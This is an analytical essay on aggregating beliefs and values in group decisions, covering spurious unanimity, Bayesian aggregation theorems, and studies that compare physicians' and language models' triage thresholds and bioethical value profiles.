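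Mongin argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose everyone in a poor country knows that a bridge to its richer neighbour will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group welcomes the first effect and dislikes the second, while the other does the reverse. If each group cares more about the effect it likes, both will support the bridge. The argument is less persuasive here than in the triage case, where the two physicians' probabilities are so far apart that at least one has probably misjudged the patient, and the shared decision may depend on that mistake. The supporters of the bridge have made no such mistake, and their agreement looks more like an ordinary compromise.

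### The charge of paternalism

Overriding a decision that everyone wants can seem paternalistic. Nehring (2005) examines this objection in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, using the example of two people who would share the profits of an investment equally. The investment returns ten times the money if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, and the other gives the reverse. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9 percent, which is just too low to be worthwhile, so they decline. Averaging their probabilities gives 50 percent for each event and a 25 percent chance of success, which would make the investment very attractive.

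The investors know each other's views and still disagree. Telling them to invest based on the 25 percent figure amounts to telling each of them to believe something different. Nehring offers two defences of their decision. One is that reasonable people can start from different beliefs, so disagreement doesn't show that anyone has reasoned badly. The other is that people have a right to make their own mistakes when only their own interests are at stake.

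Neither defence works as well when a group decides for somebody else. Nehring changes the example so that the two people are trustees managing a fund for a child. They have no legitimate personal stake in the decision, so their preferences matter only as information about what would be good for the child.

Physicians on a panel are more like trustees than investors, because the patient bears the consequences. A researcher who overrules their shared decision doesn't interfere with their lives, so the charge of paternalism has little force. It would have much more force if the researcher overruled the patient and his wife when they agreed that he should stay at home, he because he felt well and she because she feared what hospitals do to people. Metschl notes that people may insist on a unanimous choice even when they know they reached it from very different beliefs and values.

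### Why no averaging rule respects every agreement

Averaging the thresholds preserves unanimous decisions about referral, but using the same averages can reverse a unanimous decision about something else. Suppose a senior colleague has time to examine only one of two patients and would certainly make the right decision about that patient. If the colleague examines the second patient, the first, who has chest pain, stays at home. If the colleague examines the first, a protocol determines what happens to the second. Everyone agrees that the protocol has a 15 percent chance of missing an emergency in the second patient and a 15 percent chance of referring them unnecessarily.

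Each physician again has 1 unit of loss to divide between the two errors, so the protocol has an expected loss of 0.15 for both. Leaving the first patient at home has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.91 = 0.05 for physician 1 and 0.70 × 0.17 = 0.12 for physician 2. Both values are below 0.15, so both physicians would send the colleague to the second patient. With the averaged numbers, the expected loss of leaving the first patient at home is 0.375 × 0.54 = 0.20, which is above 0.15, so the colleague should examine the first patient instead.

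Economists have proved that changing the method of averaging cannot solve this problem in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that choose the option with the highest expected utility. They made four assumptions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities.
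- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- If all members hold the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another available one.

They proved that the group's probabilities must then always be those of one particular member. Even so, the group's decision can still contradict a unanimous one. If the group adopted physician 2's probability of 70 percent but used the mean threshold of 46 percent, it would refer the patient against both physicians' wishes.

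Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a related result about complete rankings of uncertain options. Suppose that the group and all its members rank options by expected utility, and that the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever every member does. Under technical conditions requiring, roughly, that the members differ enough in their beliefs and values, the group must then adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If the group must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent, no such ranking exists. Without the technical conditions, other solutions may exist.

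These theorems apply when a researcher wants one set of collective probabilities and values that can guide every decision and never contradict a unanimous panel. They don't rule out a sensible method for one kind of decision, such as averaging referral thresholds.

### Limiting the unanimity condition

The usual solution is to stop respecting some unanimous preferences. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which means death, at −5, so he should fight only if he is more than 83 percent sure of winning. Both are at least 85 percent sure, so both prefer to fight, although they cannot both be right about who is likely to win.

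Gilboa and colleagues apply the unanimity condition only to options whose outcomes depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They proved that society meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This makes averaging possible again, but society may reject the duel even though both gentlemen want it. In the triage example, the physicians disagree about the probability of an emergency, so the panel may refer the patient.

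The theorem doesn't determine whether the panel should refer, because it leaves the weights open. The collective threshold can be anywhere between 9 and 83 percent, depending on the weight given to each physician's costs, so the theorem allows either decision at the mean probability of 37.5 percent. All the weight can even go to one physician, unless the researcher adds a condition to prevent this.

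One of Dietrich's two criticisms of this solution, in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), is that agreement about a probability can itself be spurious. Everyone may believe that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Similarly, two physicians might both put the chance of an emergency at 30 percent, one because she read the ECG as abnormal and trusts the machine, the other because he read it as normal and distrusts the machine.

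Dietrich's other criticism is that averaged probabilities don't respond properly to new evidence. Suppose the patient with chest pain has a blood test whose result is 1.5 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an emergency by 1.5, which raises physician 1's probability from 5 to 7 percent and physician 2's from 70 to 78 percent. Their new average is 43 percent. But a researcher who averaged first and then applied Bayes' rule to the mean of 37.5 percent would get 47 percent. Since the mean threshold is 46 percent, the panel would withhold referral under the first calculation and refer under the second, although the evidence is the same.

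Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this. The physicians' odds of an emergency are 0.053 and 2.33, and their geometric mean is 0.35, a probability of 26 percent. After the test, the result is 34 percent whichever step comes first. Dietrich proved that, with at least three possible states of the world, a group can update by Bayes' rule only if it combines values linearly and probabilities geometrically. The proof assumes that small changes in the members' preferences don't cause jumps in the group's. Its unanimity condition applies only when the members agree on every probability, so it protects fewer unanimous decisions than the condition of Gilboa and colleagues.

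Even complete agreement on a probability can mislead an observer if the members have private information. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will answer "odd", since the other person probably drew black. If both answer "odd", the observer should conclude that both drew white and the number is even. A researcher can largely avoid this problem by giving all physicians the same notes, but it could easily arise on a ward where one doctor has spoken to the family and another has read the old records.

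### Agreement among undecided physicians

Some physicians might decline to choose because they are unsure of the probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, model such people as having a range of plausible probabilities and judging one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the range. They consider a version of the unanimity condition for undecided people, under which the group must not judge X at least as good as Y if no member does.

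The condition can fail badly, even though it seems modest. Suppose two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. In the first of two possible states of the world, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70, and in the second the reverse happens. The status quo gives each of them 0. They agree that the probability of the first state is between 20 and 80 percent. The reform is worth 10 to Ann at 80 percent and 10 to Bob at 20 percent, so neither can say that the status quo is at least as good. Under the condition, the group can't say so either. Yet the reform lowers their average utility by 20 in both states, so a group that weighs their interests equally should clearly prefer the status quo.

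Ann and Bob share the same range of probabilities, but each uses a different part of it to justify being undecided. Kurata and Nakamura proved that when members share such a range and their values are diverse enough, a group can satisfy the condition only by adopting one member's values and ignoring everyone else's. The group no longer has to do this if the condition is limited to options on which the members' values agree.

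The result shows that researchers who let physicians answer "can't decide" could misread a unanimous response. If all 25 gave that answer, they would seem to agree that the case was a close call. But some might worry about a missed emergency and others about an unnecessary referral, and a reasonable average of their views might clearly favour one option.

### Measuring probabilities and values separately

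To detect spurious unanimity, a researcher has to find out what each decision-maker believes and how they weigh the possible errors, because votes alone don't show this. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this with AI models as the decision-makers. They used physician-written descriptions of patients from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. The researchers who ran that test had varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 1,248 cases.

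Yamin and colleagues tested six GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, each at three levels of reasoning. For each case, they asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and only for a yes-or-no decision on whether to go to the emergency department in another, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other. They then found the threshold that best explained each model's decisions given its own probabilities, and converted it into a cost ratio.

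The models distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones well. On 576 cases in which physicians had clearly judged whether emergency care was necessary, the area under the curve was 0.95 to 0.99. An area of 0.95 means a randomly chosen emergency receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95 percent of the time. On the full set, which includes cases where physicians were unsure, the areas were 0.88 to 0.94 for the models at high reasoning.

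The models' decisions varied far more than their ability to rank patients. ChatGPT Health caught 48 percent of the clear emergencies and sent about 10 percent of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The other model families caught 94 to 100 percent and unnecessarily sent 12 to 28 percent of the other patients. When Yamin and colleagues gave no instructions about costs, the recovered cost ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for safety, and they varied with both the model and the level of reasoning. Generally, 80 to 100 percent of decisions matched the recovered threshold, so a single cost ratio described most of them well.

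Yamin and colleagues then told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed their thresholds when they answered without reasoning. The Claude models changed their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

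When given a ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50 percent more clear emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Changing only the values should have increased both, so the improvement suggests that the default decisions were also inconsistent with the model's own probabilities. Yamin and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT Health missed more emergencies than a single ratio could explain.

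The recovered ratios depend on probabilities that were often inaccurate. A model's probabilities can all be too low even when it ranks patients well. Suppose a model refers patients whenever it estimates their risk at above 30 percent, which implies a cost ratio of 2.3. If patients with an estimated risk of 30 percent actually have emergencies 60 percent of the time, the model's decisions match a ratio of 0.67 applied to the real risks. Its threshold would seem cautious based on its own estimates, but it would miss many emergencies. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by testing the model on cases that local clinicians have reviewed.

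### Whether the method would work on clinicians

Yamin and colleagues did not test clinicians, who would be harder to study in this way. A physician who has just estimated the risk at 5 percent will remember the figure when deciding whether to refer, and may adjust the decision to look consistent. A researcher could ask for the probability and the decision weeks apart, with other cases in between, but the physician's views might change in the meantime.

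Physicians also can't answer thousands of questions, so the choice of cases matters more. Suppose a physician refers every patient they rate at 20 percent or higher and none they rate at 3 percent or lower, and the survey has no cases in between. The cost ratio could then be anything from 4 to 32. To narrow this range, the researcher would need several cases close to the physician's threshold, and could perhaps find them by choosing each new case based on the previous answers.

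Even then, the recovered ratio might reflect more than the physician's values. A physician may refer a low-risk patient for fear of a lawsuit, or keep a high-risk one at the clinic because the nearest emergency department is three hours away. The ratio may also differ between a young parent and a frail 90-year-old, in which case a single figure would misdescribe both decisions. Researchers could check for such differences by fitting separate ratios to different groups of patients, but they would need still more answers from each physician.

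The experiment with stated ratios suggests a way to check the method. A researcher could ask physicians to treat a missed emergency as five times worse than an unnecessary referral, and see whether the ratio recovered from their decisions was close to 5. If it was closer to 15, the physicians might be understating the probability of an emergency or finding it hard to set their own values aside. Giving them an agreed probability for each case would help distinguish these explanations, provided they accepted it.

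The method only partly suits the psychiatric dilemma. A researcher could ask each of the 25 physicians how likely the patient is to harm himself after discharge, and how many unnecessary holds would be as bad as one preventable death. But a physician who thinks a competent refusal should stand whatever the risk could not answer the second question, and would discharge the patient even with a 90 percent chance of self-harm.

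## Fitting one set of value weights to a whole panel

A single cost ratio can't describe the psychiatric dilemma, which involves both a patient's refusal and the fair use of a bed, so a researcher needs weights for several principles at once. One way to get them is to ask people to compare the principles, as Page (2012) did in *The four principles* with 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. The students compared six principles two at a time: the usual four, plus confidentiality and truth-telling. Nonmaleficence had the highest average weight, 0.25, and the other five averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. But the students didn't seem to apply this preference when they judged four dilemmas, including one about a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses.

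Chandak and colleagues instead infer the weights from decisions, using a method they call VALUEPRISM. Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested the idea more narrowly in diabetes care. In *What do LLMs value?*, they asked five commercial models to compare pairs of synthetic glucose records.

### From decisions to a value profile

VALUEPRISM starts with 50 written cases, each with two options. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from dilemmas in the bioethics literature, and physicians reviewed 110 drafts and kept these 50. A first reviewer could edit or reject a draft, and a second, who didn't know what the first had changed, approved or rejected it.

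Every option has a tag of "promotes", "violates" or "neutral" for each of the four principles. The two options can't both promote the same principle or both violate it, at least two principles must be involved, and neither option may be better on every principle.

One of the cases is a choice between an involuntary psychiatric hold and discharge. The hold promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that discharge has the opposite tag for each principle. If "promotes" counts as +1 and "violates" as −1, the hold's score minus discharge's is +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice.

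| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Discharge | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference (Δ) | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |

Under the logistic model described earlier, the log-odds that a physician chooses the hold are

2w_B + 2w_N − 2w_A − 2w_J.

A regression then finds the four weights that best reproduce the votes across all 50 cases. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so the regression has no intercept, which would give a constant advantage to whichever option comes first.

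The last step turns the weights into percentages with a function called softmax:

π_v = exp(w_v/T) / Σ exp(w_u/T), summed over the four principles u.

The result is the value profile. T is a scaling constant called the temperature, and lowering it exaggerates the differences between the weights. Chandak and colleagues simulated 500 decision-makers with known weights and chose T = 0.262, which recovered those weights most accurately.

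The profile for the pooled votes of the 25 physicians is 43.7 percent autonomy, 28.6 percent beneficence, 14.8 percent nonmaleficence and 12.9 percent justice. Working backwards from these percentages gives log-odds of −0.15 for the hold, or a predicted 46 percent of physicians choosing it. If the panel voted 18 to 7 for the hold, that prediction would be 26 percentage points too low. The same four weights must also fit 49 other cases, and the calculation uses nothing about this patient except his eight tags.

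Autonomy's 43.7 percent share depends on the temperature, and the same votes would give it 30 percent at a temperature of 1. It is not the percentage of cases that autonomy decided. A profile also depends on both a group's priorities and how consistently the group follows them. A group with the same priorities that followed them more consistently would have larger weights, and doubling all four pooled weights would raise autonomy's share to 61 percent. The profiles are therefore more useful for comparing decision-makers than for stating how much any of them cares about a principle.

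### What the physicians and the models chose

The 25 physicians, all volunteers based in the United States, each chose one option in every case without seeing the tags. They disagreed a great deal (Fleiss' kappa = 0.244).

Chandak and colleagues gave the same cases to 12 leading language models in January 2026. They instructed each model to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient, and asked it about every case ten times, at a setting that lets answers vary. For 11 of the 12 models, the median decision entropy was zero, meaning the model gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases.

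A model that represented the panel would vary its decisions more on the cases that divided physicians, but these models didn't do so. In an analysis with an earlier panel of 20 physicians, the correlation between the physicians' disagreement and a model's own variability ranged from −0.18 to 0.20, and no model's correlation was statistically significant. Rewording a case also had little effect on the models' decisions. Three models departed from their usual decision less than 9 percent of the time when the researchers paraphrased a case, compared with 3 percent when they repeated it word for word. The models departed from it 23 percent of the time when the researchers reversed what a phrase implied about one of the values, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment.

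The models' written answers were more balanced than their choices. On average, the answers mentioned about 86 percent of the principles relevant to a case, including those that counted against the option they recommended.

To compare profiles, Chandak and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that runs from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common. If p and q are two profiles and m is their average, the divergence is

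½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The table gives the pooled profile and seven of the models, in order of their divergence from it.

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled physicians | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 0.016 |
| GLM 4.6 | 11.1% | 51.9% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.108 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% | 0.128 |
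| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.149 |
| Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% | 0.150 |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% | 0.167 |
| GPT 5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 0.176 |

Chandak and colleagues set a cutoff of 0.147 based on how much individual physicians differ from the pooled profile. Eight of the 12 models fell within it. The other four, at the bottom of the table, gave autonomy a weight of between 6.1 and 12.8 percent.

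A profile leaves out much of what drives a model's choices. GPT 5.2's weights imply that it favours beneficence 78 percent of the time when one option promotes beneficence but violates autonomy and the other does the reverse. But in at least three quarters of all cases, GPT 5.2 gave the same answer ten times out of ten. The 78 percent is therefore better understood as the share of such cases in which it favours beneficence than as its chance of doing so in any one case. Details that the tags don't record must determine which cases fall into the other 22 percent.

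Two decision-makers can also make similar choices but have different value profiles. Pairs of models chose the same option in 60 to 92 percent of cases, and pairs of physicians in 38 to 82 percent. Yet the models' profiles were, on average, about as far apart as the physicians'. Because a patient normally consults only one model, this spread is one reason for proposals to combine several into a jury.

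Chandak and colleagues also tested whether each decision-maker's four weights were unequal. They could reject equal weights for ten of the 12 models but only 11 of the 25 physicians. The comparison is lopsided because the test counts a model's ten answers to a case as ten observations. When all ten are the same, they provide little more information about the model's priorities than one answer would.

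### Whose values the pooled profile describes

In the individual profiles that Chandak and colleagues publish, autonomy has the largest share for 12 of the 25 physicians, beneficence for 11, and nonmaleficence and justice for one each. Only three physicians rank all four principles in the same order as the pooled profile.

No physician on the panel gives autonomy a share close to the pooled 43.7 percent. Sixteen are at 37.1 percent or below, and the other nine are at 48.3 percent or above. The gap could be an accident, since each physician's profile rests on one answer to each of 50 cases, and another 50 would change the figures. But it's a reason not to describe the pooled profile as what the typical physician on the panel believes.

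Suppose half a panel always follows autonomy and the other half always follows nonmaleficence. Every case in which the two principles conflict ends in a tie, so the regression gives them equal weights, which no physician on the panel has. A panel of physicians who were all torn between the two and chose at random would produce the same pooled profile. The regression also fits equal weights to the three physicians whose votes form a cycle, so it predicts an even split in three cases that they decided two to one.

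For some purposes, such as estimating how many patients a hospital's physicians will hold next year, vote shares are enough, and it doesn't matter whether any one physician resembles the average. It does matter when someone treats the pooled profile as an ethical position. Physicians in both halves of the divided panel could explain their choices to a patient, but neither half would accept "autonomy and nonmaleficence matter equally" as the explanation.

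### Contradicting a unanimous panel

A pooled profile can also reverse a priority that every physician shares. Suppose 18 of 25 physicians rank autonomy first, nonmaleficence second and beneficence third, while the other seven rank nonmaleficence first, beneficence second and autonomy third. All 25 therefore put nonmaleficence above beneficence. They always act on their rankings, and they judge 50 cases:

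- In 25 cases, one option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the other does the reverse.
- In 24 cases, one option promotes autonomy and the other promotes nonmaleficence. All other tags are neutral.
- In one case, one option promotes nonmaleficence and violates beneficence, and the other does the reverse.

The panel splits 18 to 7 for autonomy in each of the first 49 cases and votes unanimously for nonmaleficence in the last. The fitted weights still put beneficence above nonmaleficence, and for the last case they predict that 59 percent of the panel will choose the option that nobody chose.

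The mistake comes from treating the size of a majority as a measure of how strongly the panel prefers one principle to another. Autonomy beats beneficence 18 to 7 when the tags differ by 2 on each principle, and it beats nonmaleficence 18 to 7 when they differ by only 1. The regression fits both results by giving autonomy a smaller lead over beneficence than over nonmaleficence, which ranks beneficence between the other two. But the votes split 18 to 7 because the blocs have 18 and 7 members, regardless of the strength of the tags.

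Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a family of fitting methods, including the logistic one, has this flaw. They studied scoring functions fitted to people's comparisons of AI answers, which likewise multiply weights by features. Their theorem also covers majorities. In the example, the majority's choices form a consistent ranking of autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, and the fit contradicts that ranking as well.

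Using a more flexible formula doesn't solve the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail when the scoring function is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons are chosen to be spread evenly over all possible trade-offs and are all equally strong, although it can still contradict a consistent majority.

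The 50 invented cases meet neither condition. Replacing one of the first 25 with a second unanimous case would put nonmaleficence narrowly ahead, so the pooled ranking of two principles can depend on how many cases of each kind a researcher happened to write. VALUEPRISM's 50 cases are also unevenly spread. Autonomy conflicts with nonmaleficence in 28 of them, and justice conflicts with nonmaleficence in only 12. Another 50 cases might well have produced a different pooled profile, though the uneven spread doesn't show that VALUEPRISM's profile overrides any unanimous view.

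*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) confirms the theorem after correcting a value in its proof, and proposes a method that penalises the fitted weights for each unanimous or majority preference they violate. On a dataset that records each rater's choices separately, the method produced 16 percent fewer violations than the standard fit. It needs the votes on each pair of options and does not remove every violation.

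### Pooling votes or averaging physicians

Even when physicians agree on the ranking, pooling their votes understates how strong their priorities are. Suppose two physicians face many similar cases in which autonomy conflicts with nonmaleficence. The first chooses autonomy in 98 percent of them and the second in 50 percent.

| | Share choosing autonomy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
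| Physician 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pooled votes | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.875 | 1.95 |

Pooling the votes gives 0.74, the ordinary average of the two physicians' shares. But VALUEPRISM's weights are on the log-odds scale, and the average of the physicians' log-odds corresponds to a share of 0.875. The weight implied by the pooled votes is only about half the average of the two physicians' weights. This is because log-odds rise steeply near 0 and 1. Raising the share from 0.50 to 0.74 adds 1.05 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.74 to 0.98 adds 2.85.

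Medical statisticians call a closely related problem non-collapsibility. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) discuss it for treatment effects in *Making apples from oranges*. The odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio within its subgroups, even if every subgroup has the same one. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility together may lead to conflicting treatment decisions* traces the problem to the scale used to measure the effect. Non-collapsibility affects odds ratios but not differences in risk.

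Which average to use depends on the purpose. The first, 0.74, is the probability that a physician drawn at random from this pair would choose autonomy, while 0.875 is the probability for a physician whose weights lie halfway between theirs. The second average, which uses log-odds, is also more sensitive to extremes, since a physician who chose autonomy every time would have infinite log-odds and would make the average infinite.

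Chandak and colleagues took an approach closer to the second. Their hierarchical model gives each physician separate weights and allows for features of a case that push everyone towards the same option. It also assumes that physicians' weights vary around a group average, which keeps extreme physicians from having infinite weights. For the same 25 physicians and 50 cases, the group average weight for autonomy was 55.8 percent, up from 43.7 percent. Beneficence fell slightly to 26.2 percent, nonmaleficence to 12.9 percent, and justice from 12.9 to 5.0 percent.

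The weights change in the direction we would expect from the two-physician example. If pooling had shrunk them all by the same proportion, multiplying them by 1.65 would reverse it. That would give autonomy 56 percent and beneficence 28 percent, both close to the hierarchical figures. But it would also give justice 7 percent and nonmaleficence 9 percent, which don't match, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation. The allowance for individual cases probably had some effect too. The two analyses summarise the same votes in different ways, so the difference between 43.7 percent in one and 55.8 percent in the other isn't evidence of a miscount.

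### How much depends on the tags

The profiles also depend on somebody's judgement of which principles each option promotes or violates. When physicians tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, they agreed with one another only 59 percent of the time, which is weak agreement given that there are only three tags to choose from. For example, one physician may think that holding a psychiatric patient violates justice because it treats him differently from other patients who refuse care, while another may think that justice is irrelevant to the case.

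Chandak and colleagues then built a new set of tags, using the physicians' majority choice where there was one and the original tag where there wasn't. Of the 400 original tags, a majority supported 220 and changed 38. The other 142 stayed the same only because there was no majority. The researchers refitted every profile to the same decisions.

The ranking of the models by distance from the panel stayed mostly the same. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.788, meaning that seven of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 models switched order. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large remained closest to the physicians, and GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained furthest away.

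The profiles were much less stable. Only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle, and only two kept the same ranking of all four. The distances were probably more stable because a changed tag alters the physicians' profile along with the models', so both can move while the distance between them stays similar. The test was also lenient, because more than a third of the tags stayed in place by default. On this evidence, it is fairly safe to say that GPT 5.2 decides differently from these physicians, but much less safe to say that it puts beneficence first or to give an exact figure for autonomy.

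### The physicians' range as a reference

The pooled profile may not match any actual physician, so a distance from it means little without knowing how far physicians are from it. Chandak and colleagues measured this by drawing 25 physicians from the panel at random, with repeats allowed, and comparing each one with a profile pooled from the others in the draw. They repeated this 10,000 times. The cutoff is 0.147 because 95 percent of the comparisons gave a distance no larger than that.

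This tests a model better than asking whether it matches the majority, because it allows for differences among physicians. But it is uncertain which models fall inside the cutoff. Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro exceeded it by less than 0.004. Even GPT 5.2, the furthest outside, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.140 to 0.216, so a different sample of physicians might have placed it inside.

The range also includes a good deal of noise. A physician who answered some cases carelessly may end up far from the pooled profile, which raises the cutoff, so fewer models count as outliers. The hierarchical model narrows the range by pulling the physicians' profiles towards their group average. Under it, eight of the 12 models had a probability above 85 percent of lying outside the range, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 4.6. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were more likely to be inside than outside.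 The hierarchical model may narrow the range too much, because each physician gave only one answer per case and is therefore pulled in more strongly than the models are. Whether there are four outliers or eight depends on how much of the physicians' variation one attributes to chance.

A single distance can also hide an unusual weight. The lowest weight any of the 25 physicians gave autonomy was 16.7 percent. Six models gave it less, but two of them, GLM 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, were still inside the range of distances. GLM 4.6 gave autonomy 11.1 percent, less than Sonar Pro's 12.8 percent, but Sonar Pro counts as an outlier because its other weights are also far from the panel's. A hospital worried about patients' refusals would do better to compare the autonomy weights directly.

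Laboratory reference ranges typically cover the middle 95 percent of results from healthy people, but how common a result is doesn't establish whether it is healthy. Cholesterol levels that are typical of a population can still raise the risk of a heart attack, so doctors also use evidence about heart attacks to set treatment targets. A value profile can't be checked against outcomes in this way, because no later event could show that 17 percent is enough weight for autonomy and 11 percent too little.

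Laboratories can also decide who is healthy before they measure anyone's cholesterol, but a researcher has no separate test for which physicians have sound values, so whatever is common on the panel counts as normal. The physician who gave autonomy the most weight put 81 percent on it and 8 percent on beneficence. A model with that profile would have a divergence of about 0.115 and would pass, whether or not anyone thinks it should advise patients. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors routinely withheld cancer diagnoses from patients, and GPT 5.2 might have fallen well inside the range set by a panel of those doctors.

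The range also widens as physicians disagree more. On the panel split between autonomy and nonmaleficence, every physician would be about 0.31 from the pooled profile, roughly twice the real cutoff. A model that weighed the two values equally would match the pooled profile exactly, so it would seem more representative of the panel than any physician on it.

Chandak and colleagues describe the four models as outliers only relative to this panel and this method of comparison. Falling outside the range is a good reason to look more closely at a model. A hospital considering GPT 5.2 could find the cases in which the model overrode a patient's refusal and ask its own physicians whether they would defend those decisions to the patient.

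## Whose judgements the reference represents

Suppose 25 physicians choose between options A and B. Twenty work at academic medical centres, and 12 of those (60 percent) choose A. The other five work in community practice, and one of them (20 percent) chooses A. Option A wins with 13 of the 25 votes, or 52 percent. If a researcher gives the two groups equal weight instead, A's share is the average of 60 and 20 percent, or 40 percent, and B wins.

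If academic physicians carry a share s of the total weight, A's share is

0.6s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.4s,

so A wins only if s is above 75 percent. The panel's figure of 80 percent reflects nothing more than who took part. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they treat the two kinds of practice as two voters, whatever their sizes. If community physicians made up 90 percent of the profession and the researcher wanted to describe the profession, A would get 24 percent.

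A weighted average of two groups lies between them, so if both groups favour A, no weighting can make B win. The weights matter when the groups' majorities differ, and a small group can then have a large effect. In the example, weighting the groups equally makes each of the five community physicians count as much as four academic ones. If one more of the five had chosen A, the weighted vote would have been a tie. Weighting also can't correct for differences between these five and the community physicians who didn't take part.

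### Who sat on the existing panels

Chandak and colleagues recruited their 25 physicians directly, mainly through academic medical centres. This was a convenience sample, made up of people the researchers could reach rather than people chosen at random. Participants worked unpaid for about an hour, and the researchers kept only those who finished all 50 cases. The panel ranged in seniority from third-year residents to emeritus professors, and in specialty from urology to palliative care.

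The researchers did not weight the answers by specialty, region or type of practice, and they limit their conclusions to this panel. They also did not record where in the United States the physicians worked or whether they had formal ethics training, so nobody can weight the answers by either later. Region could well matter. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in healthcare spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did.

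Even a large majority can depend on the mix of physicians on the panel. Suppose the 18 votes to hold the psychiatric patient came from 16 of 20 academic physicians and two of five community physicians. Support for holding him would be 72 percent on the panel and 60 percent if the two groups counted equally. In a profession with nine community physicians for every academic one, it would be 44 percent, but that estimate would depend almost entirely on the votes of the five community physicians.

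A survey with wider geographical reach has even smaller groups. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, asked 52 physicians to rank answers to medical questions between March and May 2025. The researchers took 20 questions that verified physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and collected new answers from GPT-4.0 and Meta AI. Each participant ranked three unlabelled answers to each of three questions, from 1 (best) to 3, for accuracy and responsiveness.

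GPT-4.0 had a mean rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the physicians 2.53. GPT-4.0's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons and above Meta AI's in 86 of 150. The table gives GPT-4.0's mean rank in some of the groups.

| Group | Physicians | Mean rank of GPT-4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 25 | 1.55 |
| Africa | 13 | 1.59 |
| Asia | 8 | 1.91 |
| Less than 5 years in practice | 28 | 1.58 |
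| 10 to 15 years in practice | 6 | 1.56 |

The physicians' answers came last in every region and at every level of experience, so no weighting of these groups would put them first. The order of the two models is less certain. Brooks and colleagues report that Meta AI did slightly better in Europe and in a category called "Americas", but each had only one participant. Meta AI's mean ranks there are 1.33 and 1.75 in the abstract but 1.67 for both in the main text, and one physician's three rankings can't average 1.75. Giving every region equal weight would make the single European count as much as all 25 North Americans.

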